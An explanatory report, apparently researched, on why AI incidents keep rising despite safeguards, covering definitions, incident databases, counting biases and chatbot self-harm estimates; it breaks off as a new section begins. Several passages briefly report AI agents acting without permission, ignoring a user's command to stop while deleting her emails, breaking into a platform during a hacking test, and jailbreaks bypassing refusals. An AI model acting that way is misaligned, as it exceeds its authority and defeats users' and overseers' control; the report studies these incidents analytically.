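# Why AI incidents continue despite safeguards against bias, security failures and misuse

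## What counts as an AI incident, and what are safeguards meant to do?

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an artificial intelligence system causes harm, such as a wrongful arrest after a mistaken face match or a theft using a cloned voice. A safeguard is any technical, organisational or legal measure meant to prevent or limit such harm. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of Stanford University's yearly AI Index, shows that recorded incidents and declared safeguards have both risen. The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection that editors build mainly from news reports, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of 55%. Over the same year, the share of surveyed businesses with no responsible AI policy fell from 24% to 11%.

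One might expect effective policies to reduce the number of incidents. Whether the two trends conflict depends on which events are counted as incidents and what a safeguard must achieve to lower that count.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has a working definition that regulators in different countries can share. As Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, set it out, an incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these harms:

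- injury to people or damage to their health, including their mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure, which in some countries includes the financial and electoral systems;
- violation of human rights, or a breach of the laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment, with financial loss counted as harm to property.

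The definition is broad. Training a model on protected text can be an incident if it infringes copyright, even before anyone uses the model. "Use" includes deliberate misuse, so a fraudster's fake video qualifies even when the software worked as intended. Perset and Aranda reserve the term "serious incident" for deaths and harms of similar weight, and "disaster" for events that may overwhelm a community's ability to cope. A simple count of incidents ignores these differences in severity, since it counts a death and a modest financial loss equally.

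A hazard is an event or condition that could plausibly lead to an incident but has not yet done so. A near miss is a failure that could have caused harm but didn't, either because someone caught it or by chance. Perset and Aranda class near misses as hazards. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or "near harm", so the AIID's editors count many near misses as incidents. If a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, the AIID counts that as an incident and the OECD counts it as a hazard. Neither classification is wrong, because the designers of a reporting system must choose how far a risk has to have materialised. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), a study that draws on reporting in safety-critical industries, lists this as one of seven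 design choices.

If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts itself down, the AIID's rules usually don't count the event even as a near harm, because a near harm requires something outside the system to interrupt the chain of events. This rule makes sense for an archive of things that went wrong, but it excludes most cases in which a built-in safeguard worked. As a result, the total can include safeguard failures but hardly any successes.

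The AI system must also have mattered to the outcome. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. A leak of employees' data through ordinary weak access controls does not qualify just because the company had collected the data for an AI project. A chatbot's false answer that nobody relied on is normally not an incident either, nor is a security researcher's demonstration that harmed no one. Other harms are not counted because they do not occur as distinct events. The MIT AI Risk Initiative rates the severity of AIID incidents using its *Harm Taxonomy*, which does not cover damage that builds up across many events, such as the loss of jobs.

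### Bias, security failure, misuse and accident

An AI system is biased when it treats some groups of people worse than others without justification. The best-known case is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found in 2016 that it wrongly labelled black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white defendants, as Hoffmann recounts in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (2025), a study of AIID cases.

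In a security failure, an attacker exploits a weakness in the system. Atherton and McGregor give the example of someone who manipulates a company's support chatbot into handing over control of an account. In misuse, a person deliberately uses an AI system to harm others, which can happen even when the system works perfectly. In March 2025, the Chinese actor Jin Dong spoke out about swindlers who had used AI-generated videos of him to persuade fans, mostly older women, that they were in private contact with him. Some of the fans sent money.

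Accidental harm is harm that nobody intended and no attacker caused. Arkansas introduced an algorithm to set how many hours of home care disabled people received under a public health programme. It mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and Hoffmann reports incorrect calculations for more than 19% of beneficiaries. Neither the state agency nor the vendor noticed the errors until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. Accidental harm can also occur without a malfunction. After Chicago's police adopted ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire, its alerts sent officers out about 70 times a day, and officers took longer to reach people who had called the emergency number. A test of how well the system recognises gunshots would not have revealed this delay.

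One event can belong to two of these kinds. Criminals who want a commercial chatbot to write malicious software often use a jailbreak, an input designed to make a model give help that its developer trained it to refuse. Bypassing the refusal is a security failure, and what the criminals then do with the software is misuse. COMPAS also belongs to two kinds, because bias can do damage without anyone intending it. Atherton and McGregor therefore treat misuse, failure and security as overlapping ways of looking at a case.

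Hoffmann uses a finer classification of six mechanisms, several of which can apply to one incident. In a random sample of 200 AIID incidents, she linked 89 to what she calls AI failures: errors, malfunctions, declining performance and biased output. In another 48, she could not tell whether someone had misused an ordinary tool or built one to cause harm. The sample reflects what journalists choose to report, so it represents the database better than it represents AI incidents in general. Still, a large share of the recorded incidents would probably have happened even with perfect defences against malicious users.

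### Where safeguards act

The earliest safeguards shape the model itself. Developers can add examples of people whom the existing training data under-represent, or leave out material that would help an attacker. Later in training, they can reward the model for refusing dangerous requests. This makes harmful behaviour less likely but does not rule it out, because the model learns a tendency from examples and may not apply it to a request phrased in an unfamiliar way.

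The next safeguard is testing before release. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that anyone can use to score and compare models. In red-teaming, people search for inputs that make the system misbehave. A bank can test a credit-scoring model by comparing its approval and error rates across demographic groups before using it on real applications.

Once the system is in service, input filters screen what users send to it, and output filters screen what it returns. Both examine content, which is a poor guide to the user's purpose. Hoffmann points out that a guardrail against phishing emails, which trick people into revealing passwords, will probably block other emails too. Access limits avoid the need to infer users' intentions by restricting who may use a capable model or what the system itself can reach. For example, no one can talk a support chatbot into transferring an account if the chatbot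 can't transfer accounts.

Monitoring means watching the system while it runs and stepping in when something looks wrong, as when an industrial plant switches to manual control after its software detects too many anomalies. Human review gives a person the chance to check the system's output before it takes effect. In the strict form, which specialists call a "human in the loop", nothing happens until that person approves it.

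Rules and audits are the least direct safeguards. Laws, technical standards and company policies set requirements, and audits check whether organisations meet them. A rule can forbid a use outright, but otherwise it prevents harm only by getting someone to install and maintain one of the other safeguards. Rules can also limit harm afterwards by giving people a way to challenge a decision, which is how the error in Arkansas was discovered. This group includes the responsible-AI policies whose spread Stanford HAI measured.

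Developers often combine several of these measures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "defence-in-depth" for layers of independent safeguards, so that the others still hold when one fails. How much the extra layers help depends on whether they miss the same requests. Suppose each of three layers misses one dangerous request in ten. If the misses are independent, one request in a thousand gets through all three. If all three layers miss the same disguised requests, one in ten gets through, as it would with a single layer.

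Each layer of safeguards also helps only against the harms it addresses. Hoffmann argues that security practices may reduce misuse and attacks but do nothing about a working system used in the wrong setting, and better performance testing will not correct the failings of human reviewers.

### From having a safeguard to reducing harm

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* lists 2,206 measures from 47 published frameworks. It shows what people have proposed, not which measures organisations use or how effective they are. When an organisation adopts a safeguard, people tend to confuse three separate claims: that it exists, that it works in a test, and that it reduces harm in use.

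A policy document or a reviewer's signature can show that a safeguard exists, but the safeguard may still do little. The testing organisation ETS ran an English examination for immigrants to the United Kingdom and used voice-recognition software to catch people who sat the test for others. Two members of staff had to agree before a result became invalid, but this review failed to protect test takers from the software's errors. Over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings, which should have caused alarm. By Hoffmann's account, the reviewers still declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the government cancelled visas based on their list.

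A test result is better evidence if the test measures what users need. *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage* (2026) examines models that look for damaged buildings in images and report more damage when the prompt contains a misleading cue. Telling the models to rely only on what the image shows cut the cue's effect from 14.5 percentage points to 3.3, but it also lowered the detection of real damage by 21.3 points. Detection fell by 20.0 points when the models were allowed to answer "unsure", and by 14.6 when they had to criticise their own answers. A relief agency that looked only at the cue's effect would have chosen a tool that misses more damaged buildings.

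Incident totals respond only to what happens in use. Leaving near misses aside, a year's total is roughly a product:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × reporting rate

Exposure is the number of opportunities for harm, such as conversations, decisions or miles driven. The harm rate is the number of harmful events divided by exposure, and the reporting rate is the share of harmful events that reach the database. Adopting a policy or passing a test does not by itself change any of these quantities. A safeguard can lower the total only by reducing the harm rate or, in the case of some access limits, by reducing exposure.

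Even a successful safeguard may not reduce the total number of incidents. Assuming a constant reporting rate, the AIID's 55% increase in incidents between 2024 and 2025 would mean that the harm rate fell by 22% if exposure doubled, or rose by 55% if exposure did not grow. Better monitoring can also add to the count while preventing harm, because it can reveal incidents that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) calls an increase in incidents "inevitable" as the technology spreads.

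The most convincing evidence that a safeguard reduces harm in practice comes from a comparison group. A chatbot company could switch on a new filter for a random half of its users and count the harmful outcomes in both halves. Growth in use and press attention would affect both halves alike, so a difference between them would be due to the filter.

Before-and-after comparisons are easier to find but harder to interpret. In July 2025, xAI relaxed the safety filters on its chatbot Grok. Shortly afterwards, users were sharing its antisemitic replies and praise of Hitler, and xAI temporarily suspended its text responses. The timing suggests that the old filters had been blocking some replies like these. But users were prompting Grok for them, and without counts from before and after the update, nobody can tell how many the filters had prevented.

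The remaining possibility is to measure the rate of harm over time. Aviation has done so for decades, and the AI Incident Database reports an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. The figure accounts for the growth in air travel, so it shows that flying became safer, but not which of the many changes in equipment and training made it safer. Such a rate requires a harm that people can count, such as deaths, and a reliable measure of exposure, such as passenger miles. The OECD article *Name it to tame it* observes that psychological and reputational harms are harder to quantify, and Stanford HAI finds that there are no standardised data for tracking progress on fairness and privacy over time.

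## How are AI incidents counted, and what do the counts miss?

Nobody draws a random sample of AI harms, so the share that gets reported is largely unknown. Most public incident counts start from news stories. A count can rise because there was more harm, because journalists wrote more about AI, or because database editors searched harder.

### How a story becomes a record

In September 2026, prosecutors in Taipei indicted 57 people over a romance scam that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people. The scheme dated back to 2022. By mid-November 2026 the AI Incident Database listed the case as Incident 1824.

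An entry in the AI Incident Database (AIID) begins with a published report that someone submits or an editor finds. An editor then checks that the report alleges harm or near harm and that an AI system played a large enough part in the event. A new event receives its own number. If the database already covers the event, the editor attaches the report to the existing entry, so a widely covered event counts only once. Incident 1604, for example, has twelve reports. The editors describe it as a case in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability.

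The total in the AI Incident Database (AIID) also doesn't show scale, because it is closer to a count of stories than of harms. The Taiwanese scam counts once, however many victims it had. When New York's police tried out AI weapon scanners in the subway in 2024, the scanners raised 118 false alarms in 2,749 scans and found no guns. The AIID has one entry for the whole trial, although its editors note that each false alarm could count as a separate incident. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), a quarterly list of new entries, likewise gives a single incident number to the chat platform Discord's reported wrongful banning of more than 8,000 users.

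The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) leaves the work to software. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out the steps:

1. Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day, groups articles about the same happening into an "event". The AIM retrieves events tagged with AI topics, such as facial recognition or self-driving cars.
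2. A small language model discards events that look irrelevant. A larger one reads a summary of each remaining event and labels it an incident, a hazard or unrelated.
3. The models repeat this with the text of the individual articles, and the most common label wins. An "incident" becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe only a possible harm.
4. Another model writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the country and the severity of the harm, using three articles from prominent outlets.
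5. The software finds the ten existing records with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. If it doesn't, the event becomes a new record.

About 1,000 AI-related events enter this process each day. The OECD says in one place that it identifies around ten incidents and hazards a day, and in another that it identifies 30. Because most events are irrelevant, even a small error rate would matter. If the models wrongly accepted one irrelevant event in 200, they would create about five false records a day, between a sixth and a half of the total. The OECD also does not verify the news reports.

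The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository is an independent collection. Like the AIID, it draws on public reports, but it also covers automated systems that may involve no AI and controversies in which nobody has yet shown any harm. A public row over a planned surveillance system could appear in the AIAAIC Repository but not in the AIID, so comparing their totals is a poor way to judge how much harm either has missed.

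The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its incidents from the AIID and uses a language model to classify each one by the severity of the harm, the kind of risk, and whether anyone intended the harm, among other things. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test of this method on ten incidents. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research first rated the incidents separately. Their agreement on severity was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then settled on joint answers, and the team compared the answers of eight language models with these.

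Several models agreed with the joint answers on severity at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. Four of the eight models did worse than chance at assigning the risk levels in the European Union's AI Act. Clearer instructions brought the best model up to the human level, but the team wrote and tested those instructions on the same ten incidents, so the model may do worse on new ones. A chart of average severity from this tracker depends on judgements that the experts often disagree about.

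### Duplicates in the two main databases

The AIM collects articles about an event for four days. According to the OECD, later articles are likely to become a separate event. A harm that ends in court may therefore be counted several times, because a death, the lawsuit over it and the settlement can each make headlines months apart.

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched both databases for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found eight matches in the AIM for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about the problem in general, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025, too few to establish a trend.

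The AIID had two matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Human editing had kept the number down, but only six of the 12 were individual cases; three were safety tests and three were broad accounts of the problem. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many harmful conversations each entry represented, and two of the broad accounts raised their 2025 estimate above 10,000. One AIID entry can therefore represent thousands of conversations, whereas the AIM can create several records for one death.

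### What the totals show

Stanford HAI reports that the AIID recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022, then 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The AIM's monthly count peaked at 435 in January 2026, when its six-month average was 326, so the AIM adds about as many incidents in a month as the AIID adds in a year. By early December 2026, the OECD listed about 19,672 incidents and hazards.

Stanford HAI points out that both databases show a sharp increase. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both rely on press coverage, and growing demand for stories about AI would raise both counts. The MIT tracker isn't an independent check, since it uses the AIID's incidents. The AIM's series also has a break in November 2024, when the OECD introduced the language models, and the OECD is still reclassifying older records to match.

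The *AI Incident Roundup* for August to October 2025 covered 101 new entries in the AI Incident Database (Atherton, 2025). Atherton's roundup for the next three months covered 108. The database added 109 entries between February and April 2026 and 148 between May and July. By mid-November, its numbering had reached 1828, which is 210 above the last entry in the May to July batch.

The increase in entries does not necessarily mean that incidents are accelerating, because new entries can describe older events. Of the first 122 entries in Atherton's list for May to July, only 41 are dated within those three months. Another 31 date from earlier in 2026, 47 date from previous years, and three have no date. One entry, added almost five years after the event, concerns Kimberlee Williams, whom police in Maryland arrested in June 2021, allegedly after a false lead from facial recognition.

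Late additions also raise the totals for earlier years. Of those 47 older entries, 37 concern events in 2025. Stanford HAI warns that its published figures may no longer match the database because of such additions. The most recent years have had the least time to accumulate late entries, so comparing them with older years can understate an increase as easily as exaggerate it.

The OECD, whose own incident numbers are rising, says that AI incidents are receiving more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. This is a useful check on the idea that coverage of AI has simply become more negative. But the share doesn't measure the rate of harm, because the total also includes news about product launches, investments and election speeches. It can fall because companies announced more products, even if each use of AI became more dangerous. A proper adjustment would divide incidents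 by how much AI is used.

A newer kind of count is rising even faster. The Loss of Control Observatory collects reports of AI systems that escape their users' control, lie or ignore instructions. It recorded more than 300 in July 2026, almost double the number in June, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). Use of AI can hardly have doubled in four weeks, so growth in use is unlikely to explain the whole increase. Systems may have misbehaved more often that month, and people who have just read about one such case may be more likely to report their own.

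### Six filters between a harm and a record

A harmful event has to pass six filters before it is counted in an incident total. In the invented example below, only the first filter changes between the two years.

| Filter | What has to happen | Share that passes | Events left, year 1 | Events left, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | The harm occurs | – | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Detection | Someone notices the harm | 20%, then 40% | 2,000 | 4,000 |
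| Attribution | Someone recognises AI's part in it | 50% | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Recording | Someone writes it down | 50% | 500 | 1,000 |
| Disclosure | Someone makes the record public | 20% | 100 | 200 |
| Capture | The database's editors or software find it | 50% | 50 | 100 |
| Scope | The event meets the database's definition | 80% | 40 | 80 |

The count doubles although the amount of harm stays the same. Suppose the companies improved detection by installing a monitoring system that also prevented a quarter of the harm. The remaining 7,500 harmful events would then lead to 60 records, so the count would still rise by half even though the safeguard worked.

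Small changes in pass rates also multiply. If public interest in AI raised the pass rates of three filters by 16% each, the count would grow by 56%, slightly more than the AIID's entire increase from 2024 to 2025. Small changes in reporting could therefore account for the whole increase, though this doesn't show that they did.

Even organisations with detailed logs miss incidents, and a person whose benefits an algorithm has cut has no logs to search. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed four more cases in which its AI had acted without permission, two of which it rated as critical. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that the company did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

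Establishing whether AI was used is especially hard with crime. *AI Hacking Incidents*, a public list of cyberattacks in which attackers reportedly used AI, had 289 entries by 17 November 2026. Its compilers grade the evidence of AI use. In 146 cases, the model's provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator had stated that AI was involved and had evidence such as the attacker's prompts. In 110, a security firm or agency had inferred it from traces such as the style of the code, and in 33 the evidence was weak. Only 57 of the attacks had reports from two or more independent publishers. The number of listed attacks rose from five in 2023 to 177 in 2026, but attackers can keep an attack off the list by removing traces of AI from their code.

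Some harms go unrecorded. The number of false alarms in New York's subway is public because the police counted every scan during a trial. In ordinary service, an officer might search a passenger's bag after a false alarm, find nothing and not record the search. Failed attacks also go unreported, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, so even a complete list of successful attacks would not show how often security measures had worked.

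Companies may also keep their incident records private. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) cites a report by the news site Axios that AI companies had logged at least tens of thousands of incidents involving AI agents. Most were not known to have caused real-world harm, so the scope filter would probably have excluded many of them anyway. Still, Atherton's group for agents and cybersecurity had only 11 new entries from May to July. If the companies published 1% of their logged incidents and the editors accepted them, that group would gain hundreds of entries. Compulsory reporting could have a similar effect.

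Incident counts depend heavily on where people look, as the entries on Kosovo show. Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated videos around the country's 2026 election, began reading the local press, then worked backwards through older coverage. Fifteen of the new entries concern Kosovo, including 14 of the 25 in the political influence group. AI fakery may well be common in Kosovan politics, but nobody has searched the local press of every other country in the same way. Atherton says such clusters partly reflect what he researched.

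An automated monitor does not depend on one editor's curiosity, but it can still miss incidents. The AIM draws on what the OECD considers reputable international outlets, and its search page offers a choice of Arabic, English, French and German. It could easily miss a fraud that only an Albanian-language website has covered.

Counts also differ in scope. The AIID, which accepts near harms, has an entry for an autonomous bus that hit a stone wall in Toyooka, Japan, in November 2026 without hurting anyone on board. Stanford HAI's figures for the AIM exclude hazards, so they would omit such a case unless the damage to the wall counted as harm to property.

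### Which harms are easy to see

Incident databases over-record harms that easily become public, relative to other harms, even if the individual reports are accurate. When lawyers file documents with invented citations, opposing counsel look up the cases, judges object, and the court publishes its order. At least nine of the new entries from May to July concern false citations or quotations in court. Robotaxi accidents are also hard to hide, because they happen in public and the vehicle carries the company's name. Politicians and celebrities who find their faces in fraudulent advertisements often denounce the ads to reporters.

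Discrimination by AI systems often goes uncounted because the people affected can't easily detect it. A rejected job applicant sees only one decision. Finding out whether the software treats one group worse than another requires comparing many decisions, and the employer usually holds the data. The applicant may not know that software was involved. One new entry in the AI Incident Database (AIID) concerns an allegation that Eightfold AI's tools secretly scored job applicants. Even when someone makes a statistical comparison, as ProPublica did with the COMPAS program, an investigation covering thousands of people can produce only one story.

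Among the first 122 titles of new entries from May to July, only one alleges that a system treated a group worse than others. It concerns AI-assisted layoffs at Meta that are said to have fallen disproportionately on employees on protected leave. Wrongful arrests after face matches may also involve racial bias, but a single arrest can't establish it. MIT lists "Discrimination & Toxicity" among the three most common categories in the AIID, but that label covers both biased decisions and offensive content. A screenshot of a chatbot's racist remark is far easier to publish than an analysis of a bank's loan decisions.

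The near absence of discrimination incidents from the newest records is therefore not evidence that safeguards against bias have worked. If anything, successful auditing would raise the count at first.

Mengesha and colleagues say that incident counts generally include too many acute, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow, widespread ones. Some harms are too private for the news, such as a troubling conversation between a chatbot and a suicidal person who tells no one about it. Others become too common to be reported. Once fake sexual images circulate in many schools, a case at another school may no longer be news, so the count can level off while the abuse spreads. For such harms, Mengesha and colleagues recommend using surveys and data from the companies that run the services.

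### A changing mix of incidents

Recorded incidents now seem to involve deliberate misuse and synthetic media more often than they used to, and systems that weren't capable enough less often. Failures of the AI itself accounted for 45% of the AIID incidents in Hoffmann's sample. In Atherton's batch of 148 entries from May to July 2026, 48 (32%) are in groups that consist mostly of such failures: errors in legal and other formal records, accidents with vehicles and robots, and harmful chatbot conversations. Another 64 (43%) are in the groups for scams, political influence and sexual imagery.

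The two classifications don't match exactly, and Hoffmann could assign several mechanisms to one incident. The editors' choices also affect the shares. Without the 15 entries from Kosovo, the share of scams, political influence and sexual imagery drops from 43% to 37%. Atherton cautions against reading any of the groups as a measure of how often a harm occurs. The direction of the change is still plausible, because criminals now have cheap tools for cloning voices and faces that they didn't have a few years ago. Many of the new entries describe this kind of cloning, from fake kidnapping calls to fake endorsements by heads of government.

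The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the AIM's reports into 14 themes and finds that some have grown as a share of coverage, some have come and gone, and some have declined. A theme's share can decline even as its number of cases grows. If failures of AI systems went from 45% of 233 incidents to 32% of 362, their number would still rise from 105 to 116. The shift towards misuse is therefore not evidence that testing has made AI systems more reliable. It does suggest that better testing for errors addresses a shrinking share of the incidents in the databases, since fraudsters who use voice-cloning programs benefit when the programs work well.

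### What a count can say about safeguards

One well-documented record can prove that a safeguard is fallible. In February 2026, an AI agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, although she had told it to stop. If the report is accurate, this case alone shows that commands to stop do not always work. Collected records can also reveal kinds of failure that nobody had thought to test for. After removing duplicates and unfounded allegations, researchers can treat the number of remaining cases as a minimum for the true number.

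Incident databases reveal little about how often safeguards work, because they rarely record successes. A falling total is also weak evidence that incidents have declined, since the AIID's editors might have had less time or newspapers might have covered the subject less. Surveys don't depend on news coverage. In Stanford HAI's survey, the share of businesses reporting an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, but firms can report only what they have noticed and are willing to admit.

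Trends are more trustworthy than totals if the bias in the counts stays constant. Mengesha and colleagues argue that a stable bias cancels out when researchers compare two periods, so a database that always misses 99% of cases will still correctly show a doubling. The AIM's new method and Atherton's searches in the Balkans both changed that bias. Monitoring systems make trends even less reliable because they alter both the harm and its detection at the same time.

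Detection and reporting are more likely to stay constant for a narrow class of harm that is hard to conceal. Suppose one country's courts began requiring lawyers to certify that they had checked every citation. If recorded fabrications then fell there but not in similar courts elsewhere, the rule would probably be part of the reason, since judges in both places would go on noticing and publishing the cases as before.

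## Are incidents growing faster than the use of AI?

The available evidence suggests that incidents are probably not growing faster than the use of AI. Rough estimates suggest that AI did less harm per use in 2025 than in the previous two years, but total harm still seems to have risen because use grew so fast. For some of the most serious kinds of misuse, nobody has the figures to make such an estimate.

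### How far the harm rate has to fall

The number of recorded incidents is the product of exposure, the harm rate and the reporting rate, so growth in use can raise it even when safeguards reduce the harm rate. When exposure grows by a factor of g, total harm falls only if the harm rate drops by more than 1 − 1/g. Safeguards therefore have to cut the rate by more than half if use doubles, by more than two thirds if it triples, and by more than 90% if it grows tenfold. If use triples two years in a row, safeguards have to cut the remaining rate by two thirds each year, or about 89% in total, to keep total harm from rising.

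When use grows more slowly, a smaller cut in the harm rate is enough to keep total harm level. ChatGPT went from 300 million weekly users in January 2025 to about 850 million in December, so the harm rate had to fall by about 65% to offset that growth. In late February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million. Growth since December was therefore very roughly 30% a year, which a cut of about a quarter would offset. But weekly users are only one measure of exposure, because the same people can send more messages or hand over longer tasks.

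Some recorded incidents don't come from ordinary use. The OECD's news monitor, for example, counts a research finding as an incident in its entry *ChatGPT-5 Provides Unsafe Mental Health Advice, UK Study Finds* (2025). If more researchers test chatbots, such entries will increase even if no more users are harmed.

### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues avoid relying on the reporting rate by estimating harm and exposure from other data. They begin with a "monitoring question", which specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm, and over what period. For chatbots, they consider conversations in which American users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and ask in how many of these per calendar year the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them.

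No company publishes that number, so they combine partial sources in three steps:

1. **Users.** They take ChatGPT's weekly users, the American share of them (about 18%) and ChatGPT's share of traffic to AI sites. This gives about 34 million weekly American users of all chatbots in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
2. **Relevant conversations.** OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applied to every chatbot and every month, this share yields about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
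3. **Undesired responses.** From OpenAI's test results, they infer that ChatGPT's default model responded badly in about 60% of such conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. That makes about 2.4 million conversations with undesired responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

The 0.15% sounds small, but the newsletter Platformer calculated that it meant about 1.2 million people a week worldwide.

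Exposure therefore tripled, while harm grew about 1.7-fold. The harm rate in 2025 was 1.7/3, or roughly 0.55, of its former level. Mengesha and colleagues print this fraction upside down, but their result is right. That means the share of relevant conversations that went wrong fell from 60% to about 33%, a cut of roughly 45%. Offsetting a tripling of use would have required a cut of two thirds.

They sort such results into four trajectories:

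| Trajectory | Exposure | Harm per exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling | Keep monitoring |
| Escalating | Rising | Rising | Act urgently |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising | Protect the people still exposed |
| Receding | Falling | Falling | Continue the present strategy |

Self-harm involving chatbots is labelled "mitigating", even though the total harm grew by two thirds. Mengesha and colleagues warn that the label can apply even when harm is large and growing, so it should be reported with the underlying totals.

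They also attach weights to the possible results. They assume that each harm total could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure total by a factor of 1.5, then draw many random values from these ranges. The harm rate falls in about 82% of the draws and rises in about 14%. They treat only the difference, about 68 points, as a usable signal and divide it between "mitigating" and "escalating" in the same proportion. The final weights are 58.6% for mitigating, 9.8% for escalating and the remaining 31.6% for unclassifiable. The result is firmer for driverless cars, which have better data because their operators must report crashes, and "mitigating" gets a weight of 91%.

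### What the chatbot estimate rests on

Mengesha and colleagues calculated the fall in the harm rate rather than observing it. They multiplied the number of relevant conversations by the share of undesired responses in OpenAI's tests to get the number of harmful conversations. Dividing harmful conversations by relevant ones returns that same share, averaged over the year, so the finding that chatbots became safer per conversation restates OpenAI's test result.

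As a result, errors in the 0.15% estimate largely cancel out. Those errors could be sizeable, because OpenAI made the estimate in October 2025, warning that it might change materially, and Mengesha and colleagues extended it back to January 2024. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) shows that the mix of users by age, gender and country has also been changing. Suppose the true share in 2024 was 0.10%. Relevant conversations would then have grown 4.5-fold and harmful ones 2.5-fold. Total harm would look much worse, but the harm rate would still have fallen to about the same 0.55 of its starting level.

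Errors in the share of undesired responses don't cancel. OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to provoke bad responses, and it cautions that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic, so the totals of 2.4 and 4 million are probably too high. OpenAI also counts any response that falls short of its guidelines as undesired, even if the response didn't encourage self-harm. The clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

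The proportional improvement matters more to the trend than the level does, and the available measures of that improvement give conflicting results. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5 on two self-harm tests. Acceptable responses rose from 87.4% to 93.3% on the test concerning users' intent and from 80.5% to 89.0% on the test concerning instructions.

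However, when the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, gave the same 120 prompts to GPT-5 and its predecessor GPT-4o, the new model produced 63 harmful responses and the old one 52 (Booth, 2025, *ChatGPT upgrade giving more harmful responses, tests show*). The group blames GPT-5's "safe-completion" mechanism, which it considers less effective than the earlier system of refusals (MLex, 2025, *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says*).

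| Measure | Models compared | Change in bad responses | Growth in use this would offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, estimate from real traffic | GPT-5, August to October | −65% | 2.9-fold |
| OpenAI, automated grading of hard conversations | GPT-5, August to October | −61% | 2.6-fold |
| OpenAI, self-harm intent | GPT-5, August to October | −47% | 1.9-fold |
| OpenAI, self-harm instructions | GPT-5, August to October | −44% | 1.8-fold |
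| OpenAI, ratings by clinicians | GPT-4o to October GPT-5 | −52% | 2.1-fold |
| Campaign group's test, reported by Booth | GPT-4o to GPT-5 | +21% | None |

A gap of 11 responses on 120 prompts could be partly chance. OpenAI's own tests have a different weakness. The company built them around cases that its existing models handled badly, so a new model will tend to look better than they did.

The series that Mengesha and colleagues use, from 60% down to 8%, implies an improvement of 87% between GPT-4o and the October version of GPT-5. The clinicians found only 52% for the same pair. How much this matters is easiest to see at the two ends of the period:

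- In January 2024, 0.15% of 34 million users is about 51,000 relevant conversations a week, of which 60%, or 31,000, went wrong.
- In December 2025, 0.15% of 243 million is about 365,000 a week. If 8% went wrong, that makes 29,000, so safeguards had just kept pace with a sevenfold growth in use.
- If the clinicians' figure is nearer the truth, about 29% went wrong in December 2025. That makes 105,000 a week, more than three times as many as in January 2024.

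The annual totals do not show this because, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge, their method cannot detect changes within a period. Their assumptions imply that about three quarters of the harmful conversations in 2025 took place before August. If the campaign group is right that the first GPT-5 was no improvement, and all the progress came in October, the total for 2025 would be nearer 5 million and the harm rate about 70% of its 2024 level. The rate would still have fallen, but that conclusion would depend entirely on OpenAI's assessment of the October version.

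### An index for AI in general

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) look for an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. Their report on insuring AI agents, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, presents one index of incidents and another of use, both for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems.

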